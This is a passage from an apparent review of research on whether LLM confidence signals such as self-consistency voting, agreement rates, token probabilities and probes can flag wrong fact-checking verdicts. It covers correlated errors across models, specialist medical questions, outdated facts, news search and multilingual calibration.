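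*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, an August 2026 study, tested voting, which picks a model's most common answer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered every question at least 64 times. Voting over 64 answers was less likely to be right than picking one answer at random on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

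Voting can hurt on most questions and still raise average accuracy, because many small losses can add up to less than a few large gains. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of six questions and a 70% chance on each of four others. Voting lowers the six to nearly zero and raises the four to nearly 100%, so average accuracy rises from 34% to about 40%.

Agreement among answers didn't identify the questions on which voting would reduce accuracy. One rule accepted the most common of eight answers if it had at least three quarters of the votes, and otherwise used a vote over 64. It used 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama as always voting over 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points, so it saved computation without improving the answers. When at least three quarters of all the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time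 for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Certainty did not help in choosing among samples that gave different answers. In the study's further test of Qwen, even samples that differed from the most common answer had median odds of at least 780 million to one for the chosen option letter over the next most likely letter. As with verdicts given after written reasoning, the probability mostly reflected what the model had just written.

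These were small models answering very hard questions, and Llama barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't seem to help stronger models either. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote, mainly because weighting changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases.

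### An audit of 265,000 answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement among a model's repeated answers as a confidence score, using data from 53 students in a graduate computer science course. Each student compared two models or two kinds of prompt, sampling every question 50 times at a temperature of 1. Together they collected 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

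Questions with higher agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer in all 12 combinations of test condition and question set, but the rank correlations were only 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. The difference may be due to chance agreement, which is rare on AIME because it has a thousand possible answers. True/false verdicts are closer to GPQA in this respect. The table gives the GPQA results, with GPT-4.1 mini's first row taken from the same comparison as GPT-4.1's.

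| Model | Wrong on all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong on those questions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed. Its error rate on all the questions was only slightly higher, so accepting only high-agreement answers would barely have reduced the error rate. Its answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but they were no more accurate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine, where models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to certain mistakes.

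Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. The students wrote their own prompts, and on average two or three of them ran each question under the same condition. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question on 28% of the GPQA questions, and for at least one student on 50%.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding asked 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders, sampling each version 50 times. After shuffling, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although with so few questions the confidence intervals overlap. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. A fact-checking prompt that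 always lists its labels in the same order could produce false agreement in the same way, so it makes sense to vary the order between samples.

Agreement between samples was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling than for choosing which model to use. Stopping early cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 with the same error rate. But a system that passed low-agreement questions to a larger model reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini on every question, because the larger model was no better at the low-agreement questions.

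Ding then ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall and was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, with a rank correlation of 0.74. High agreement was therefore a much better sign of a correct answer for Sonnet than for Opus.

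The models in the audit are all older than today's best, and nobody recorded which exact versions of GPT-4.1 the students used, though a small repeat with a known version also found more agreement without more accuracy. Some GPQA questions look ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which makes confident errors seem more common than they are. The questions are also deliberately difficult. A fact-checker that is right on 90% of its claims could be wrong on 48% of its high-agreement verdicts only if it had few such verdicts.

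### The same problem in more accurate models

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 questions from finance exams and company reports. The models got most of them right. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and compared the original answer with the answers to three variants of each kind.

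Of 23,170 results, 8.7% were wrong. Accepting only results with a consistency score of at least 0.8 kept 89.7% and lowered the error rate to 5.8%. The rejected results were wrong 34% of the time, so inconsistency was a good warning sign. But 60% of all the errors were among the accepted results, because the models were consistent on nearly all results.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold would not help, since the proportion of consistent errors hardly changes as the threshold rises. This is largely because of their scoring formula, which compares four answers and drops the score from 1 to 0.59 if one differs from the others. On the multiple-choice questions, a threshold of 0.6 therefore accepts almost the same results as a threshold of 1.

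The formula also affects another of the main findings, that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) were identical in every variant. Exactly 942 of the consistent errors were on multiple-choice questions, where a score of 0.8 already requires four matching answers. The 77.7% figure therefore adds little to the 60% figure, which is the better evidence that consistent errors persist in stronger models.

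### Whether a second model helps

If a model repeats its own mistakes, another model might catch them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found much more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option between 50% and 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model.

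These percentages have different denominators. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model gets 25 of those questions wrong. On 15 of the 25, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, and on 10 of those 15 it repeats that answer in every sample. Tan and colleagues would divide the 10 by all 100 errors and report an overlap of 10%. Ding would divide the 15 by the 25 questions that both models missed and report 60%.

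Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two parts of this overlap in a formula:

shared wrong answers = share of cases where both are wrong × share of those where they give the same wrong answer

The first share counts only cases where at least one model is wrong. Ding's percentages correspond to the second share alone.

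The gap narrows when Ding's results are measured as a share of GPT-4.1's errors, which is closer to the denominator Tan and colleagues used. Judging by its overall accuracy, GPT-4.1 probably missed about 24 of the 46 questions it had in common with the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 on 10 questions, and Opus 4.7 did so on six, which is roughly 25% to 42% of GPT-4.1's errors. The rest of the gap could come from question difficulty, the four fixed options, or Tan and colleagues' requirement that the second model repeat the error every time.

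When two models give true/false verdicts and both are wrong about a claim, their verdicts always match, so the second model repeats the first one's error whenever it is also wrong. Suppose each model is right on 80% of claims. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of claims and be wrong on 5.9% of those. If the second model is wrong on half of the claims that the first one gets wrong, they agree on 80% of claims and are wrong on 12.5% of those. A second opinion still helps in this case, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

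Larger comparisons confirm that models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

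Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors. If the two models erred independently, they would be expected to share about 45 errors of any kind. Some of this overlap would occur even between models with nothing in common, because some questions are harder for every model.

Adding many more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote could not show which model was right. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

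Choosing less similar models helps a little. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by compressing 38 models' responses to everyday prompts. Responses with similar structure compress better together, so poor joint compression suggests that the models write differently. After correcting for length and the characters used, they picked the most varied groups of five models. On ten other sets of questions, majority votes by these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random. Requiring four of the five to agree made the varied groups abstain more often, but they were no more accurate on the questions they answered.

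### Using a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't ask the second model for an answer. In their cross-model probe, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier uses its hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong. Another classifier does the same with the first model's hidden states, and the program combines the scores:

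error score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on separate validation data. The probe takes less computation than sampling ten answers from the second model, because the model processes the text only once.

Adding the second model improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all eight combinations of four models and two question sets. When the classifiers were trained and tested on the same question set, AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the classifiers were trained on one question set and tested on the other, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

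The next table shows how the choice of second model affected results for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Second model's score alone | Both scores combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
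| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

Models from the Llama family helped slightly more than Qwen models of similar size, which is some evidence for choosing a different family, but size mattered more. The two large models did nearly as well alone as in combination with the first model, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weighting gave the first model no weight. Much of the gain may come from the larger model containing more information, in which case it could check the claim itself. The gains from the small models are better evidence that different models contain complementary information, but they were only 0.01 to 0.02.

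Like other classifiers of this kind, the probe requires labelled answers and access to hidden states, in this case from both models. Tan and colleagues tested it on question answering rather than true/false claims.

### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors could come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, but they tested neither explanation. Testing the first directly would require varying how often a false statement appears in the training data and counting the resulting errors. *HALoGEN* (2025) takes a less direct approach by searching models' training data for the wrong facts they produced. This separates falsehoods found in the data from errors a model made when the data contained the correct fact or neither version. Finding a falsehood in the data doesn't prove that it caused the error.

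Models can also learn to make confident errors from data that contains no false statements. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on profiles of fictional people and controlled how strongly a person's surname predicted facts such as their birthplace. When the link was strong, the models used surnames to guess facts about people absent from the training data, and signals based on token probabilities and hidden states became much worse at detecting the errors. Models with up to a billion parameters had the same problem.

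The evidence from real models is weaker. Wang, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three other models factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and sampled ten answers to each. The answers to a question agreed more when the people and things named in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This fits the surname experiment, but a fact can also be easier to learn correctly when those names often appear together, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that the association caused errors.

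There is better evidence that later training makes agreement among a model's answers less reliable. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the answers with the model's accuracy. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but instruction-trained versions and base models that reasoned in writing first were often poorly calibrated.

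Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' good calibration to how they are trained. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to close the gap. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't push the model to match its probabilities to its accuracy in this way.

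*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction-trained models were worse calibrated than base models, and identified the later training as the root cause. Neither paper counted self-consistent errors, but such errors would be rare in a well-calibrated model, because answers with agreement near 1 would nearly always be right.

Althoubi isolated the effect of written reasoning by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Switching it doesn't change a model's parameters, so differences in training can't explain the results. He sampled eight answers per question on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate for both models on all five sets, for example from 65% to 77% for the smaller model on GPQA.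 The increase remained when he compared only questions that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which offset much of the harm to voting. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, and voting over eight samples did not become clearly less useful. But agreement was slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the models reasoned. On the four question sets other than the main mathematics one, the larger model's AUROC was 0.83 with reasoning and 0.89 without it.

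This measure of matching errors doesn't work for true/false verdicts because two wrong answers always match. A fact-checking version of the experiment would have to count the claims on which every sample is wrong, with and without reasoning. Althoubi dropped a similar count from his analysis because it depended too much on the models' overall accuracy.

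## Specialist claims, changing facts and languages other than English

A confidence signal that works on familiar claims can fail on another kind of claim without any visible change in the scores. Suppose a checker gives half its verdicts a certainty of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, in both geography and pharmacology. In geography, the verdicts scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time and those scored 0.65 are right 65% of the time, so the signal is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.73. In pharmacology, both groups are right 70% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.5.

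Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, found a similar contrast in multiple-choice questions on 14 topics. Entropy predicted models' errors with an AUROC of 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. They concluded that entropy predicts errors on questions that depend on knowledge, but not on those that depend on reasoning.

Testing whether a signal still works on a new kind of claim requires labelled examples, but not very many. If a checker is right on 70 of 100 labelled claims, a useless signal will score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of such samples. A score near 0.78 would therefore be good evidence that the signal is still informative.

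### Specialist medical questions

Medicine is a good place to test this because its questions range from routine to very hard. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions each from MedQA (drawn from the US medical licensing exam), the health and biology parts of MMLU-Pro, and MedXpertQA (specialist medicine). The model answered each question once from memory and once with five retrieved documents. The confidence signal was the margin between its two most likely options.

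| Questions | Options | Right from memory | Right with retrieval | Change in points | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3 to 10 | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 10 | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.506 |

The margin separated right answers from wrong ones well on the two easier sets, where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most, the margin did no better than chance. Other signals didn't help either on a sample of 200 specialist questions. The largest probability, entropy and stated confidence all had AUROCs of about 0.39, and agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.52.

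She and her colleagues then tried to correct the margin. Reversing its order changed the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.494, and a rescaling that kept the order left it unchanged. They also weighted each question by how closely it resembled those in MedQA. This identified the specialist questions as unfamiliar but didn't predict which ones the model would get right. The best combination of methods reached 0.507. A correction can also ruin a working signal. On MMLU-Pro, weighting by resemblance alone cut the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160.

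This model was mostly guessing, which makes its result less striking than it looks. If it could reliably answer about 5% of the questions and picked at random among ten options for the rest, it would get 14.8% right, and nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Because no signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, even a perfect measure of which answers were guesses would predict correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.68.

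The paper also reports three different AUROCs for the margin on MedXpertQA: 0.506 in the main results, 0.45 in a comparison of signals and 0.391 on the sample of 200. Chance could explain much of the variation, since a useless signal tested on 200 questions with about 30 right answers would score between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. The margin looks useless in all three results, but the paper's stronger claim that higher confidence went with wrong answers is doubtful.

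The benefit of retrieval is uncertain too. All the documents came from MedQA's training set, so they were a poor match for the specialist questions, yet those questions gained the most. Without a control that used irrelevant documents, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the retrieved ones. A change of prompt can help by itself, as the empty search prompt did in Badshah and colleagues' experiment. The paper's counts of changed answers also don't match its accuracies. On MedQA, retrieval corrected 23 answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, which is a gain of 1.2 points on 500 questions, not the 2.4 points implied by the accuracies.

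### Five newer models

She and her colleagues repeated the test on five newer and much larger models, with 200 questions from each set. They measured stated confidence because the service they used did not provide token probabilities.

| Model | MedQA: right | MedQA: AUROC | MedXpertQA: right | MedXpertQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
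| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

Guessing can't explain these results. By the same calculation as before, a perfect measure of knowledge would have an AUROC of at least 0.87 for every model on the specialist questions. Only Qwen3.7-Plus kept some signal, with a weak AUROC of 0.614.

The paper concludes that all five models show the same pattern, but only the first three in the table clearly do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 had little or no signal to lose on MedQA. The MedQA figures are also imprecise because the models made few mistakes. DeepSeek's AUROC, for example, depends on only eight wrong answers. These results show that confidence can fail on specialist questions, but not that retrieval would have helped, because She and colleagues don't report the newer models' accuracy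 with retrieval.

### The cost of always searching

She and her colleagues advise retrieving evidence for every question in subjects where nobody has checked the model's calibration. Where someone has checked it, they would use the model's confidence to decide whether to retrieve evidence. They also suggest testing on the hardest questions available and distrusting any signal with an AUROC below 0.55.

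This advice makes sense when a missed error does far more harm than a wasted search. But Qwen2.5-32B already answered 81% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so at least four in five searches had no error to correct, and searching lowered accuracy slightly. Even on the specialist questions, retrieval turned 13 correct answers into wrong ones.

Searching every time also doesn't settle which answers to accept, because the model was still wrong on 74% of the specialist questions with retrieval. She et al. don't report whether the model's confidence became more informative after it read the documents. Until someone measures that, a specialist would need to review a model's verdicts on claims this hard.

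### Facts that change after training

A model can be certain and consistent even when its information is out of date. Andy Burnham was the UK's prime minister in October 2026. A model whose training data ends in 2025 has learned from many texts that say Keir Starmer is prime minister and none that say Burnham is. Asked whether Burnham is prime minister, it would likely put nearly all its probability on "False" and repeat that verdict in every sample. Its explanations would probably name Starmer whether the prompt told it to argue for or against the claim. Each signal would correctly reflect what the model had learned, but the verdict would be wrong.

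A claim about a fact that has changed is more dangerous than one about a new event, such as the earlier example of a mayor who resigned last week, because the old answer is still in the model's parameters. For a new event, the model has no stored answer, so its certainty may well be low enough to trigger a search.

Many studies of confidence leave out claims whose truth changes over time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) does not cover them, and *Shared Doubt* (2026), which tests confidence across languages, removes time-sensitive questions from one of its two datasets. Good results in studies like these therefore provide little evidence about current affairs.

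Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested how well different signals identify answers that have changed since a model's training cutoff. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to label 3,511 questions for each of six models from four families. Methods that use correctness, uncertainty or consistency had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. A simple classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on facts it had not seen in training.

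The models therefore seem to contain some information about which of their facts are likely to be out of date, even though it doesn't affect their confidence. The classifier may be detecting kinds of facts that change often, such as who holds an office. If so, a fact-checker without access to hidden states could get part of the benefit by searching for any claim about a current office-holder, price, law or record, however certain the model is.

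### Searching for recent news

Web search can give a model facts it could not have learned in training, as long as it finds the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day's test had 150 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC News reports in six languages, 2,100 in total. In a test with web search switched off, the chatbots got 51% to 61% right, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could often infer a plausible answer about events they had never read about.

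With search on, the best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right across the two weeks, and GPT-5 got 85.0%. They would probably be less accurate as fact-checkers. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 points on a later day's questions when the chatbots had to write their own answers, and BBC pages are easier to find than those of most outlets.

More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or missing the relevant content. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. The study measured accuracy and citations, not confidence, but the pattern suggests that certainty can be misleading after a search. If the model reads a page about a similar but different event, it may be very sure of what the page says. Ten samples that all use that page will also tend to agree.

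In another test, closer to fact-checking, Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some questions so that they rested on a false premise, as a user might by misremembering a story. Systems that scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. The most vulnerable one accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. False claims often contain one wrong detail in an otherwise true story, so accuracy on well-formed news questions is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would catch them.

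### Answers that change from day to day

Repeated samples usually come from a single session, so they can't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to measure this. For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They assessed the answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included timeliness (whether an answer is current and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be stale) and consistency (whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and to reworded versions of the question).

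The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact also found chatbots presenting old information as current or missing changes to a policy or figure. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. The report covers 22 questions, mostly about British public life, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

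A chatbot's answer should change when the facts do, so a different answer on a different day may be correct. If a benefit rate rises on a Monday, the chatbot should give the old figure on Sunday and the new one on Monday. A chatbot that gives the old figure on both days is consistent but wrong on Monday. To tell an update from an error, an evaluator needs the correct answer for each date.

Several chatbots also described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For example, the claim that prescriptions are free is true in Wales, but many adults in England have to pay. A model that has learned one of these rules well can assign high certainty to its verdict even though the right answer depends on the nation. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem unless some of the sampled answers mention the other nations.

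Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several chatbots gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about those images and claims.

### A confidence threshold chosen in English

A signal can weaken when the same claim is written in another language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models trained to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options, much as a true/false checker does. The tasks included answering knowledge questions, judging whether one text implies another and detecting harmful content, with matching items in English and 13 other languages.

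Accuracy outside English was 3.5 percentage points lower on average, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. For each model, Du and colleagues then found the confidence threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. The table gives the results for some of them, with changes in percentage points.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
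|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer answers. Pooling results across languages could easily hide this increase.

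The losses were larger on the tasks that matter most for fact-checking. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. In the category that includes natural language inference, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and confidence by 2.2. On reasoning tasks, both fell by 1.4 points. Methods that look for contradictions between explanations depend on natural language inference, so they may also work less well outside English.

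Setting a separate threshold for each language restores most of the accuracy. With 50 labelled items in a language, accepted answers were 93.7% accurate on new items, and with 500 they were 94.9% accurate. But the ranking of answers was also worse outside English, with an average AUROC of 0.867 against 0.889, and a new threshold can't fix that. Restoring 95% accuracy left coverage at an average of 73% in the other languages, and at 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

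The choice of model can matter as much as the language. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. In German, Spanish and Malay, no group of models lost more than 2.2 points. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports a similar difference in judging whether an answer to a question is correct, a task close to fact-checking. AUROC fell from 0.978 in English to 0.956 in Hindi for Jev, the commercial model from the earlier negation test, and from 0.968 to 0.866 for a Qwen model.

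Claims that people wrote in the target language are a safer test of a checker than machine-translated English claims, which may make the checker look more accurate than it is. Du and colleagues tested models on the same items translated by a person and by a language model, and the models did better on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. On one inference test, they scored 87.1% on those translations and 81.2% on the human ones, compared with 91.2% in English.

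### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Because confidence differs between languages, a system that uses it to decide which cases to recheck will treat languages unequally. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of small models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The smaller model in each pair answered every question, and the system passed the half with the lowest margins to the larger model.

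Hossen and colleagues found that the task affected how well low confidence picked out the errors that the larger model would correct. The AUROC was 0.705 for identifying the topic of a text, 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.510 for questions that required knowledge and reasoning. On the knowledge questions, 63% to 86% of the answers in the most confident fifth were wrong. Part of the reason, as with the specialist medical questions, is that the smaller models got only 15% to 21% of these questions right.

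The system passed English questions to the larger model least often, at 44% on average compared with 51% to 53% for the other three languages, because the models were more confident in English. In one test, the highest and lowest rates differed by 30 percentage points. Passing on the same share of questions in every language raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it in the other three by about half a percentage point or less.

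Du and colleagues' results, in which the other languages fared worse, don't necessarily conflict with this. In both studies, confidence tended to be lower outside English, so a shared threshold sends more of those cases for checking. But in Du and colleagues' tests, confidence fell less than accuracy did. A fact-checker with one threshold for all languages could spend more of its reviewers' time on Tamil claims and still publish more wrong verdicts in Tamil. Hossen and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the gap may be a different size in current systems.

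### Fact-checking results by language

Studies of fact-checking itself provide less evidence about confidence. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,523 claims in many languages and recorded how often each model gave no verdict. The rate varied by language and by model. GPT-4o performed best and also most often gave no verdict. The number of claims differs by language, with 23,215 in English, so some of the variation may come from the claims themselves.

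*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that the available evidence also depends on the language. This limits how far searching can make up for a poor confidence signal. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it, but often relied on English pages whose details differed from the original report. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

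Some fact-checking systems first translate claims into English, on the grounds that models are more accurate in English. For a claim about local news in India, translation could help the model understand the claim but make its search less likely to find the outlets that covered the story.
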